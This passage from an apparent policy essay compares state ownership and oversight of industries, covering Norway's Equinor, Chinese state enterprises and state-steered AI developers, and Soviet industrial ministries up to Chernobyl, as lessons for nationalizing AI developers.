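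The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv had exposed the scale of the trouble earlier that year. In June the board commissioned a review led by the accounting firm PwC, which drew on more than 120 interviews and on documents going back to 2005. Equinor (2020) published the conclusions in October. The reviewers found that the company had pursued growth at the expense of value and control. It had expanded faster than its accounting, land management and purchasing departments could handle, and too few of its senior managers understood onshore production. The reviewers also found that the company had begun correcting these problems in 2014 and that managers had regularly reported on this work to the board. So for about six years the board knew of serious control problems that the ministry, by its own account, did not fully know about.

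A narrow majority on the parliamentary committee at first wanted to question witnesses behind closed doors, arguing that they might reveal financially sensitive information. Equinor officials said they had no such information to release. Economists and newspaper editors protested, and the committee opened the hearing. Terje Erikstad, an editor at Dagens Næringsliv, accused the parties of protecting their own former oil ministers. The charge is plausible, since parties from both sides of politics had held the oil ministry while the losses built up.

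The company's leaders were franker at the hearing than the ministers. Svein Rennemo, a former chairman, said the board should have turned the American projects down. Helge Lund, a former chief executive, took responsibility for the company not noticing the control problems sooner. Ola Borten Moe, oil minister when the trouble began, stressed that nobody had foreseen the fall in prices. Tord Lien, minister from 2013 to 2016, said the ministry should have received more information but had followed up well enough on what it had.

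Lien's defence is weak because others had already asked Statoil to disclose more. In 2011 the Auditor General, who checks the government on parliament's behalf, called for greater openness from the company. In 2014 financial regulators asked it to report its American results separately, but it did not agree until 2020. According to newsinenglish.no's *Oil ministry scolded over Equinor*, the Auditor General concluded that the ministry had demanded too little information about operations abroad and paid "exaggerated attention" to oil production.

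In December 2020, a majority of the parliamentary committee called the ministry too passive for an owner of 67% of Equinor, Hart Energy reported. Lawmakers found no occasion in recent years when the government's talks with the company had changed what it did. Members from the governing parties replied that they did not see what the ministry could have done differently, since Norway traditionally keeps state companies at arm's length and has no seat on Equinor's board.

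Both sides had a point. Keeping ministers at a distance from the company makes it harder for them to misuse it, but also lets them avoid knowing about problems and then avoid blame for them. Regular meetings did not solve this, because the company decided what to bring to them. The failure is not unique to state ownership, since private investors, who held the other third of the shares and had their own money at stake, did not stop the American purchases.

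### The safety record

Norway also separates safety regulation from ownership. The Petroleum Safety Authority, set up under a government resolution of December 2003, answered to the labour ministry, while the oil ministry managed the state's shares. No single body therefore had a dual mandate to promote the industry and regulate its safety. The Office of the Auditor General (2019) investigated the regulator's performance, focusing on 2013 to 2017, and concluded that its supervision had made little difference to companies' conduct in the cases examined.

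Equinor was involved in three of the four main case studies. One began with a serious well-control incident on the drilling rig Songa Endurance in 2016. The auditors counted five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes. After the 2010, 2012 and 2016 incidents, the regulator ordered Equinor to work out why its earlier remedies had failed. Equinor's own investigators concluded that putting financial concerns ahead of safety had played a key part in the 2016 incident. Such direct evidence on the safety test is rare, and it counts against the company.

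Another case was a 2016 gas leak at Mongstad, a plant on the west coast. Equinor had cut maintenance spending, had not corrected all the faults the regulator had pointed out, and knew more about the problems than it disclosed. The regulator knew about earlier leaks and a large maintenance backlog, but its audit that year examined management systems without inspecting the plant.

The regulator had strong powers but rarely used them. In the period under investigation, it never imposed a fine, and it halted operations only once. It usually issued an order and then accepted the company's word that the work was done. The auditors found it troubling that even Equinor, which was responsible for over 70% of Norwegian petroleum activity, did not follow up on the regulator's notices.

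The worst case of misplaced trust involved another operator, the Italian company Eni. It told the regulator that it had dealt with serious faults on its Goliat platform, including poor control of ignition sources, when it had not. The regulator let the platform start up in 2016 and did not stop it until autumn 2017. This case is imperfect evidence against blaming state ownership, because the Italian state is a large shareholder in Eni. The auditors chose their cases for risk and significance, so these were not average installations. They noted that safety in the industry had improved over many years, despite a setback after 2014, and that the regulator generally handled accidents and reports of concern well.

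The problems at Equinor continued after the audit. In 2020 a fire at its gas plant on the island of Melkøya threatened the nearby town of Hammerfest. The fire started in gas turbines whose filters the company had not replaced since 2015, despite advice to do so after a gas leak in 2019, according to newsinenglish.no's *Violations found at Equinor gas plant*. The regulator also criticized staffing, risk analysis and emergency preparations. Its director, Anne Myrvold, said the regulator had seen poor maintenance in several investigations of the company. Anders Opedal, Equinor's new chief executive, admitted that maintenance and safety had not been good enough.

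Audits from 2026 are less dramatic. Offshore reported that in March the regulator, by then the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, inspected the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field and found five breaches, including inadequate alarm monitoring and a slow firewater system. An audit of emergency preparedness on Martin Linge B, a contractor-run storage vessel at another Equinor field, found no breaches. Two audits of different things cannot establish a trend, but the Valemon findings suggest that Equinor still neglects some of the routine work that prevents accidents.

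### When separation works

The split between company, ministry and regulator became known abroad as the Norwegian Model, and development institutions considered recommending it to other oil producers. In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, Thurber, Hults and Heller examined whether it deserved this reputation by comparing the performance of oil sectors in ten countries that had organized them very differently.

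They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the three functions. Separation had worked where the state was highly capable and political parties really competed for power. Leaders without serious rivals often did well enough with a single body that ran the business and made the rules, although a change of leadership might upset this arrangement. Where the state lacked capacity, combining the functions until it had more could produce better results. Countries with lively political competition and weak institutions had the most difficulty, because no one could control the whole sector and separate bodies were hard to make work.

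Ten countries are too few to isolate the effect of one administrative choice. More importantly, the three researchers measured oil-sector performance, and a dictator's oil company can perform well without being accountable to the public. Their result therefore does not show that separation is unnecessary for accountability or safety, though it does suggest that copying Norway's administrative structure would be a poor plan for a country without Norway's civil service.

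Norway formally divided oil policy, regulation and commercial operations among three bodies in 1972, but Statoil still overrode the ministry for a decade. That changed when an opposition party that had campaigned against the company won power and found officials who knew the industry and were tired of losing to Statoil. The United States has competing parties, but to supervise a nationalized AI developer it would also need officials who knew frontier models as well as Norway's knew oil.

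### Norway on the three tests

Norway held the company to account fairly well, but slowly. Journalists, auditors and members of parliament established what had gone wrong in America, and the company's leaders had to explain themselves in public. But about a decade passed between the purchases and the hearing, and the penalties were mild. In 1987 Johnsen and his chairman had lost their posts over a large cost overrun at the Mongstad refinery, whereas Eldar Sætre, the chief executive when the American losses came out, retired. Norway could absorb the delay because its losses were financial.

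Equinor's safety record is mixed at best. According to its own investigators, the company put money ahead of safety in at least one serious incident. It also repeated mistakes after the regulator had warned it. Separating the regulator from the owner did not prevent this, because the regulator was reluctant to punish anyone. The ministry, as owner, did not make up for that reluctance. It paid exaggerated attention to production, so it was unlikely to press the company to produce less and maintain more.

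Norway succeeded most clearly at dispersing power, though part of that success has since been reversed. The 1984 reform ended Statoil's sole control of licences and strengthened two Norwegian rivals, Norsk Hydro and Saga. Norsk Hydro took over Saga in 1999, with Statoil acquiring about a quarter of Saga's licence interests. Statoil then absorbed Norsk Hydro's oil business in 2007, so Equinor dominates Norwegian production today. Most of the oil money goes to the treasury and from there into a sovereign wealth fund that invests abroad, so Equinor does not dominate the state's finances the way people feared in 1981.

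## China: state enterprises and state-steered AI companies

Norway's parliament could summon Equinor's leaders and question them in public. The managers of China's state enterprises answer to the Communist Party, which also controls the legislature, the courts and the press. The Chinese state owns the country's oil companies, railways and largest coal mines, but it leaves most AI development to private companies and steers them by means other than ownership.

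### Who appoints the managers

In 2003 the central government created the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC, to act as shareholder in its largest companies outside finance. These "central enterprises" include the main oil, electricity and telecommunications groups. SASAC typically owns all of a parent company, which holds most of a subsidiary listed in Hong Kong or Shanghai. Private investors can buy shares in the subsidiary but have no vote in the parent that controls it.

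*We Are the (National) Champions* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2013) maps these groups and finds that SASAC lacks the full power to appoint top managers that controlling shareholders usually have. At 53 of the most important central enterprises, the Party's personnel office, the Organization Department, chose the chairman, the chief executive and the Party secretary.

The Party treats these posts as part of a political career. In April 2011 the chairman of the oil company Sinopec left to govern Fujian province, and the Party replaced him with the head of a competitor, CNOOC. An executive who may soon run a rival or a province has good reason to please the officials who decide his next post, even when doing so costs the company money.

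Each central enterprise also has a Party committee, usually led by the chairman. After a campaign that began in 2015, most of these companies changed their charters to require the board to hear the committee's view before deciding important matters. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) found that some private companies had also made these changes, although the policy covered only state enterprises. Private companies with political connections were more likely to do so.

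Citizens own these companies in theory but have almost no control over the managers. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, receives an annual report on state assets but neither confirms nor dismisses executives. From 1994 to 2007, state enterprises did not pay regular dividends to the treasury.

The Party can punish managers harshly. Jiang Jiemin ran the oil group CNPC and then, for a few months in 2013, SASAC, before the Party's investigators removed him. A court later sentenced him to 16 years in prison for bribery and abuse of power. His patron, Zhou Yongkang, had also run CNPC before taking charge of China's police and security services. A court sentenced Zhou to life in prison in 2015. It found that he had used Jiang and another official to help relatives and associates make about 2.1 billion yuan.

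This is elite capture by nearly any definition, and it involved the security services. But Zhou was a rival of the new leadership, and the court tried him in secret. His conviction is good evidence that the system allowed large-scale capture, but weaker evidence that it catches those responsible, because colleagues with better connections may have escaped.

### Coal deaths and ownership

Coal mining is a better test of safety, because thousands of mines with different owners dug the same fuel in the same country. In the early 2000s, official Chinese figures showed roughly one death per million tons of coal in large "key" state mines, three or four in local state mines run by provinces and counties, and around ten in small mines run by townships, villages or individuals.

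The political scientist Shaoguang Wang reports in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006) that village mines caused about three-quarters of the coal industry's deaths in the 1990s and had a death rate almost ten times that of state mines. The tenfold gap probably applies only to the key state mines. Village mines produced about half of China's coal in the mid-1990s, so if they had three-quarters of the deaths, their death rate would be about three times that of all state mines together.

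Much of the gap has causes other than ownership, so it is weaker evidence for state ownership than it looks. Ventilation and gas monitors cost a small mine more per ton than a large one. Owners of village mines expected the government to close the mines and wanted quick profits. Many of their managers were former farmers, and only 49% of the 8,512 who sat a qualifying exam in 2002 and 2003 passed. Measuring deaths per ton also makes mechanized mines look safer than they are. If a mechanized mine produces ten times as much coal per worker, its death rate per ton will be ten times lower even when each miner faces the same danger.

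Comparing state mines with one another removes most of the effect of ownership, but large differences in safety remain. The local state mines had about three times the death rate of the key state mines. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* compares two state mines in the city of Huaibei, one whose managers put safety first and one whose managers concentrated on costs. The researchers found that the cost-cutting approach drew attention away from safety and encouraged dangerous behaviour. Two mines are a small sample, but they show that managers can run state mines either way.

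The history of the state mines supports the same conclusion. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal output doubled within a year. Wang records that deaths in state mines rose from around 700 a year in the early and mid-1950s to 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. Local officials wanted to please their superiors with more coal, so they opened mines with little thought for safety, even though no private shareholders were demanding profits.

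In the 1990s, state mines neglected safety for commercial reasons. The government had paid for much of their safety equipment until 1988, and deaths fell sharply during the 1980s. The government then replaced this funding with a charge on each ton of coal, but after it began to free coal prices in 1993, it could no longer control how the mines used the money. From 1996 to 2000 the state mines were supposed to invest 840 million yuan a year in preventing gas, dust and fire accidents, but they invested about 400 million. Many also hired out shafts to short-term contractors, who had little reason to stop work for repairs.

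Statoil's soft budget constraint had let its managers overspend. When Chinese coal managers lost their soft budget constraint, they cut spending on ventilation. A government that imposes commercial discipline on a state enterprise therefore needs to protect safety spending separately, or managers may cut it too.

Local governments could have enforced the rules, but they were also responsible for jobs and tax revenue, and counties and townships relied on small mines for both. Some also needed the mines to pay their own officials' salaries. Officials often had a private interest as well. Some secretly sat on the boards of mines they were supposed to inspect, or took payments from the owners.

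### Targets and false reports

From the late 1990s the central government took safety more seriously. It closed more than 50,000 small mines between 1997 and 2001, and strengthened its inspectors. By 2004 the national death rate was 3.08 per million tons, down from 5.86 in 2000. On that year's output this comes to about 5,900 deaths. (Wang's article gives 3,639, which does not fit his own rate.)

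The improvement then accelerated. Official counts, which historians of the industry such as Tim Wright have to rely on, put coal-mining deaths at nearly 7,000 in 2002 and 931 in 2014, while output more than doubled. Some of the improvement followed a kind of nationalization. From 2009, the coal province of Shanxi forced small mines to merge into large groups, most of them state-owned, and cut the number of mines from about 2,600 to about 1,050. The mergers changed size, equipment and ownership at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in deaths which change mattered most. State ownership did not prevent disasters such as the gas explosions that killed 214 people at the Sunjiawan mine in 2005 and 108 at the Xinxing mine in 2009.

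The official counts also have a serious weakness because officials had an incentive to underreport deaths. In 2004 Beijing began to give each province a yearly ceiling for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it damaged their chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found that the number of provinces dropped sharply just past the ceiling. Honest reporting would have put about as many provinces just above their ceilings as just below, so the drop suggests that officials hid or reclassified deaths to stay under the limit.

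Mine owners had their own reason to help hide deaths, since a reported death could close the mine. Wang notes that owners of village mines already covered up deaths, often with local officials' knowledge. The ceilings gave higher-ranking officials a reason not to look into them.

But the decline is probably not entirely false. Officials can hide one death more easily than an explosion that kills fifty people, and closing thousands of primitive mines should save lives. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines in provinces that extended the incentives to city officials. This could mean that the incentives worked or that more people had a reason to lie.

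*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), an earlier study by the same two economists, found that among listed companies in dangerous industries, those with senior executives who had held high government posts had two to three times the worker death rate of those without such connections. The pattern also held within individual companies over time, so it can't be explained only by well-connected people joining dangerous companies.

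Before accidents, inspectors reported fewer major violations at the connected companies, but the difference disappeared in years with fatal accidents. Connections therefore seem to have done more to help companies avoid the cost of complying with safety rules than to protect them after someone died. The effect was weaker where safety officials' promotions depended on meeting targets, so the targets that encouraged false reporting may also have made inspectors less willing to do favours. This matters for nationalization because a state enterprise is well connected from the start. Its managers may have worked with the inspectors, and may outrank them.

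### The Ministry of Railways

Until 2013 China's Ministry of Railways ran the trains, planned new lines, set safety rules and investigated accidents. For most of its history it also had its own police and courts. Liu Zhijun, minister from 2003, used this authority to build the world's largest high-speed network within a few years. The government dismissed him over corruption in February 2011, but the ministry kept up the pace and opened the Beijing–Shanghai line on June 30, a day before the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary.

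Three weeks later, on July 23, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou in eastern China. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then wrongly showed a clear track where the first train was standing.

Workers broke up and buried part of the wreckage at the site within a day or so, and many people suspected the ministry was destroying evidence. Users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, spread photographs and mocked the ministry's explanations. Newspapers investigated with unusual freedom until censors ordered them to stop. The government dug up the wreckage, promised an open inquiry and, after criticism, removed railway officials from the investigating panel.

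The inquiry published its findings in December 2011, three months late. It blamed serious design flaws in the signalling equipment, the ministry's approval of that equipment without proper checks, and railway staff's poor handling of the emergency. It named 54 people for punishment, including Liu. The report was probably far more critical than one the ministry would have written about itself. Still, the most senior person it blamed had already lost his post, so his successors and the leaders who had praised the rapid construction faced few consequences for the accident.

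In July 2013 a court gave Liu a suspended death sentence, later commuted to life imprisonment, for abusing his power and taking bribes worth about 64.6 million yuan. He had helped the businesswoman Ding Shumiao and her associates win very large railway contracts. Liu could promote officials, set the timetable and steer contracts, and no outside regulator could delay a line to check its equipment.

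The government abolished the railway ministry in March 2013. A new company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains and the debts, and a new National Railway Administration took over safety. This formally resembled Norway's separation of Statoil from its regulator, but the last railway minister became the first head of the company and kept his rank, above that of the chief regulator. In 2016 the chief regulator left to run the company. A regulator who hopes for that job may hesitate to anger its current holder. The railways still had a good safety record afterwards, with no high-speed collision on the scale of Wenzhou in the following decade. However, the government had also lowered train speeds in 2011, so the effect of the new structure is hard to isolate.

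### What the state owns in AI

The leading Chinese AI developers began as private companies. In August 2026 the ownership-tracing firm WireScreen examined the five start-ups it considers the leaders, leaving out established technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The table gives its main results (*Built and Owned*, 2026).

| Company | Who controls it | State holdings traced |
|---|---|---|
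| DeepSeek | Founder, with 81.6% | 0.28%, one national fund |
| Moonshot AI | Founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, eighteen government bodies |
| StepFun | Not clear while it rebuilds its share register | Shanghai state funds and others, shares unknown |
| MiniMax | Founder, through shares with extra votes | None given |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

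DeepSeek refused outside money for years, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund. When it sought investors in spring 2026 to pay for computing power and staff benefits, news reports disagreed about which state fund would join. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, named the Big Fund, which finances Chinese chipmakers, as the lead investor. The company register does not support this. In July, Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that the register now listed the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, with a stake of about 0.28%. The confusion probably arose because the two funds are related. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the AI fund's first 60 billion yuan came from the Big Fund's third phase.

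The deal also closed. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a small interest in one of the participating private funds, told the stock exchange that investors had paid by June 17 and that the investment was complete, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). Its filing is the best public evidence of the price, which implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, so the state fund's share was worth about 1 billion yuan.

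The state fund's tiny share may matter more than its size suggests. WireScreen reports that the round's commercial investors agreed not to sell for five years and accepted non-voting shares, which left the state fund as the only outside investor with a vote. It cannot outvote Liang, but it can attend shareholders' meetings and ask questions.

State companies bought more of DeepSeek in a second round that autumn. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) listed China Mobile, China Telecom and an arm of Citic Securities among the backers of an investment vehicle that now holds 17.3% of the company. China Mobile and China Telecom are central enterprises, so the Party chooses their leaders. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites press reports that state capital supplied 27% of the round, which would be just under 5%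 of DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not confirmed the 27% figure. Liang also owns 99% of the firm that manages the vehicle, so he keeps control of its DeepSeek shares.

The state's holdings in Moonshot are larger but harder to see. None of the thirteen direct shareholders of its Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen traced each fund and partnership back to its own investors and found eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1%. The national pension fund had the most, 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%. SASAC had 1.3%.

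The 18.1% is a poor measure of Beijing's influence over Moonshot. These percentages describe a claim on profits, which may carry no control. An investor in a fund usually leaves the voting to the fund's manager, and nothing suggests that the eighteen bodies act together. The calculation also covers only Moonshot's Chinese company, but foreign investors and founders may hold their shares through a parent company abroad that publishes no shareholder register in China.

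### Control without shares

Beijing has more direct ways to influence these companies. In April 2026, agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, not to accept American capital without clearance. The United States had already restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Founders therefore have fewer places to raise money and depend more on state funds and Chinese technology companies.

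The state also restricts where researchers can go. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, several private companies have asked senior engineers to hand over their passports. The practice began at DeepSeek. Companies justify it on the grounds that the engineers may know state or commercial secrets, and present it sometimes as their own policy and sometimes as official guidance. It works as an informal exit ban that no court reviews. An engineer who does not know whether the order came from the company or the government can hardly challenge it.

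The Manus case went furthest. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports, in March 2025. After an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, dismissed staff there and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

China forced the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, which had moved abroad and was based in Singapore, apparently without owning a share in either company. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the reversal. The order cited national security, and Meta was preparing to comply in August, more than three months after the block, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion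 Manus AI deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September.

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also runs shopping sites and cloud services. The Chinese state had shown its power over the company before it reportedly took a stake in one of its subsidiaries. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma had criticized them in a speech. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. In early 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that an arm of China's internet regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, the kind of stake that Chinese companies compare to a golden share.

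Developers must also register AI services with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, and the rules cover political content as well as security. The government has a say in funding, sales, staff travel and public release, but founders still choose most of what their companies research and build. This arrangement is closer to soft nationalization than anything in the United States, though how close depends on how often officials use their powers, which they mostly do in private.

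### Why Beijing has not nationalized them

One reason China has not nationalized its AI developers is that it has little need to. The Cairo Review describes China's approach as steering, and argues that a government with so many ways to direct a company gains little from seizing it. SASAC, for instance, has pushed central state-owned enterprises to build more computing capacity, which private developers can rent. A developer that depends on state computing power will probably listen to the state on other matters.

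Nationalization could also damage what makes these companies valuable to Beijing, which is largely their researchers. Those researchers can leave for a competitor or, if they still have their passports, for another country. A ministry could quickly take over DeepSeek's offices and computers, but it might struggle to keep Liang's staff working as hard under officials who reward obedience. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents focus heavily on attracting talent and improving its pay. The travel limits work against this aim, since researchers who expect to lose their passports may choose to work elsewhere from the start.

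Private owners also provide most of the funding. Liu reports market estimates that Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. If DeepSeek fails, Tencent and other investors will lose far more than the state will. Full state ownership would move that risk to the treasury, which would also be expected to rescue the company.

Zhang sees a larger strategy, which she calls "platform state capitalism". The state attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave, much as a large internet platform treats its sellers. In her view, the investment in DeepSeek helps align its products with Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has already worked with Huawei to run its V4 models on Huawei's hardware. The exit controls fit her theory well, but the investment fits less well because DeepSeek was working with Huawei before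 the state fund had bought anything, and American limits on chip exports gave it a strong reason to do so anyway.

Beijing might still take over an AI company if the company became indispensable and refused to cooperate, or if there were a war over Taiwan. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would first try tighter licences, compulsory access to models and direct instructions. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, are deeply involved in military work. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a Chinese company with military contracts would have little freedom to disclose them.

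### China on the three tests

China punishes managers far more severely than Norway does. Equinor's chief executive retired after the American losses came out, while Liu Zhijun went to prison for life. But Chinese managers answer to the Party, which decides whom to investigate and how much to publish. The public had the most influence after Wenzhou, when people could share evidence online faster than censors could remove it. The public has much less influence over AI. When Manus told its users in August that it would delete some of their data, it cited regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming the country or the rule.

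China's coal mines show that a powerful state can put safety first if its leaders want to, though it needs independent people to count the deaths. State mines let thousands of people die when the officials above them wanted more coal, and neglected equipment when they had to make a profit. After the central government tied officials' careers to the number of deaths, reported deaths fell by more than four-fifths, and much of that fall was probably real. Beijing's known interventions at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Manus concerned money, staff and foreign ownership, so they give little indication of whether it would delay a dangerous model while an American rival moved ahead.

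State ownership has concentrated power in the Party, which appoints the managers of competing state companies and can move them between companies. Power is somewhat more dispersed in AI, where at least ten developers compete, although Tencent has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen studied. None of these developers can resist the state as openly as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. Nationalization would take away the main freedom they still have, which is to compete with one another.

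## The Soviet Union: industrial ministries

Unlike China's government, which steers its AI developers mostly without owning them, the Soviet government owned nearly all of the country's factories, mines and power stations from the early 1930s until 1991. For most of that time it ran them through ministries that each controlled one branch of industry. An industrial minister was in effect the chief executive of a national monopoly and a member of the government.

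### Targets, bonuses and hidden capacity

The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, chose the country's priorities. Gosplan, the state planning commission, turned them into targets for the ministries, which divided the work among their factories. Nobody at the top could follow every factory, so officials combined the factories' reports before passing them up and added detail to orders before passing them down. Ericson's *Command Economy and its Legacy* (2019) argues that this let the leaders concentrate on a few important goals, but also shielded most decision makers from the consequences of their decisions.

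Subordinate officials knew more than the planners and used that to their advantage. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians found in Stalin-era archives. Ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. They also withheld information, sometimes citing national security. Some of this was self-defence, because superiors changed plans constantly. Historians searching the ministries' archives found only one finalized annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

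Factory managers had their own reasons to hide what they could produce. Missing a monthly target by 1% could deprive a manager of a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his salary. Planners also tended to raise the next target after a good result, so managers held back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors in a good year and 110 in a year when steel arrives late. Its first target is 100. The manager earns 1,000 rubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each extra tractor, but nothing if he misses it. Planners raise the target to match his best output so far and never lower it. An open manager makes as many tractors as he can, while a cautious one beats each target by two.

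| Year | Capacity | Open manager: target | Output | Bonus (rubles) | Cautious manager: target | Output | Bonus (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 1,400 | 100 | 102 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 102 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 | 104 | 106 | 1,040 |
| 4 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 106 | 108 | 1,040 |
| Total | 460 | | 460 | 2,400 | | 420 | 4,160 |

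The cautious manager earns 1,760 rubles more, and the country gets 40 fewer tractors. The cautious manager earns more only because the steel is late. If it always came on time, the open manager would earn 4,400 rubles, slightly more than the cautious one. But Soviet suppliers were often late, so managers had good reason to keep something in reserve.

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice between a higher bonus now and harder targets later. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, challenge the conventional conclusion that such managers produce below their potential. David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good results. Keren's *The ministry, plan changes,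 and the ratchet in planning* responds with East German data in which planners did raise targets, and interprets Granick's Soviet sources differently.

The Soviet government tried to fix the problem with a bonus that also rewarded managers for accepting an ambitious target. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses this reform. Such a bonus works only if the manager trusts his superiors not to use his honesty against him the following year, but Soviet superiors could change any plan.

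Stalin's different remedy was to keep Gosplan fairly small and not hold it responsible for output, so its leaders could report bad results without admitting their own failure. They therefore didn't share the ministries' incentives, but they were still vulnerable to Stalin. He had Gosplan's chairman, Nikolai Voznesensky, shot after rivals turned Stalin against him.

### Why ministries hoarded and fought

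The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint to explain shortages in socialist economies. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland's summary of the argument. The state never closed an enterprise for losing money, so managers hardly cared what their supplies cost. They kept asking for more steel, labour and machinery, and their combined demand exceeded what the country could produce. The resulting shortages gave them another reason to hoard.

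Stalin could not credibly threaten to stop covering enterprises' losses. Suppose an unfinished steelworks has used up its budget, needs another 40 million rubles to complete, and will then be worth 60 million. The state gains by paying, whatever it said beforehand, and a manager who expects this has little reason to stay within the budget. Gregory and Harrison trace this problem, known as the soft budget constraint, to Stalin's industrialization drive and his inability to commit himself to financial discipline.

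Private companies can have soft budgets too. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2004) conclude in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)* that the problem can arise in any economic system, though Maskin writes elsewhere that planned economies have been especially prone to it. A private AI developer might also expect a rescue if its collapse would threaten the stock market.

One party ruled all the ministries, but they competed for steel, money and skilled workers. A ministry that could not rely on the others for parts had good reason to make its own. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led a campaign against disloyal managers when he ran the Party's control commission, then ardently defended managers as minister of heavy industry. Stalin complained that one of Ordzhonikidze's deputies was turning the Party into "a conglomerate of branch groups". Gregory and Harrison found no serious disagreement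 in the Politburo over basic policy after 1930, but its members fought for their own departments because Stalin held each member responsible for his department's results.

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev replaced most industrial ministries with regional councils, partly to end this behaviour. The councils favoured their own regions instead, and his successors restored the ministries in 1965.

### The nuclear ministry and Kyshtym

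The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, founded in 1953, made nuclear weapons, and its dull name helped hide this. It ran uranium mines, laboratories, warhead factories and closed cities that did not appear on public maps. Efim Slavsky was its minister for most of the period from 1957 to 1986.

Its Mayak plant in the southern Urals made plutonium. In the rush to build the first Soviet bombs, Mayak began pouring radioactive waste into the Techa River in 1949, exposing about 28,000 people in villages downstream. On 29 September 1957 the cooling system failed on a tank of highly radioactive waste. The liquid dried out, and the remaining salts heated up until they exploded. Wind carried part of the waste some 300 kilometres to the northeast. Officials moved about a thousand people away within ten days or so, but took more than a year to finish evacuating about ten thousand others.

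Officials did not tell the villagers why they had to leave. A regional newspaper likened the glow in the sky to the northern lights. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's city was secret. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, revealed the accident to Western readers in 1976. American intelligence had kept quiet about what it knew, and Britain suppressed findings about its own reactor fire at Windscale, which also happened in autumn 1957. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989, so for 32 years people living on contaminated land had no official explanation to challenge.

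### What specialists knew before Chernobyl

The ministry also designed reactors for power stations, including the RBMK. One of these, the fourth unit at Chernobyl in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association, an industry body, also cites a United Nations committee's count of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Some estimates put the eventual death toll in the thousands, but that many extra cancers would be hard to detect among those that occur anyway.

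That August, Soviet scientists told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an extremely unlikely series of violations. Western experts largely accepted this. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). The report includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former Chernobyl engineer. He may have had some sympathy for the operators, but the IAEA's advisers agreed with his commission's main criticisms of the design.

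The RBMK reactor had two faults that were especially dangerous together. One was a positive void coefficient, which meant that the chain reaction could speed up as more of the cooling water boiled. The water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, and it absorbed fewer as it boiled. The faster reaction could then boil still more water.

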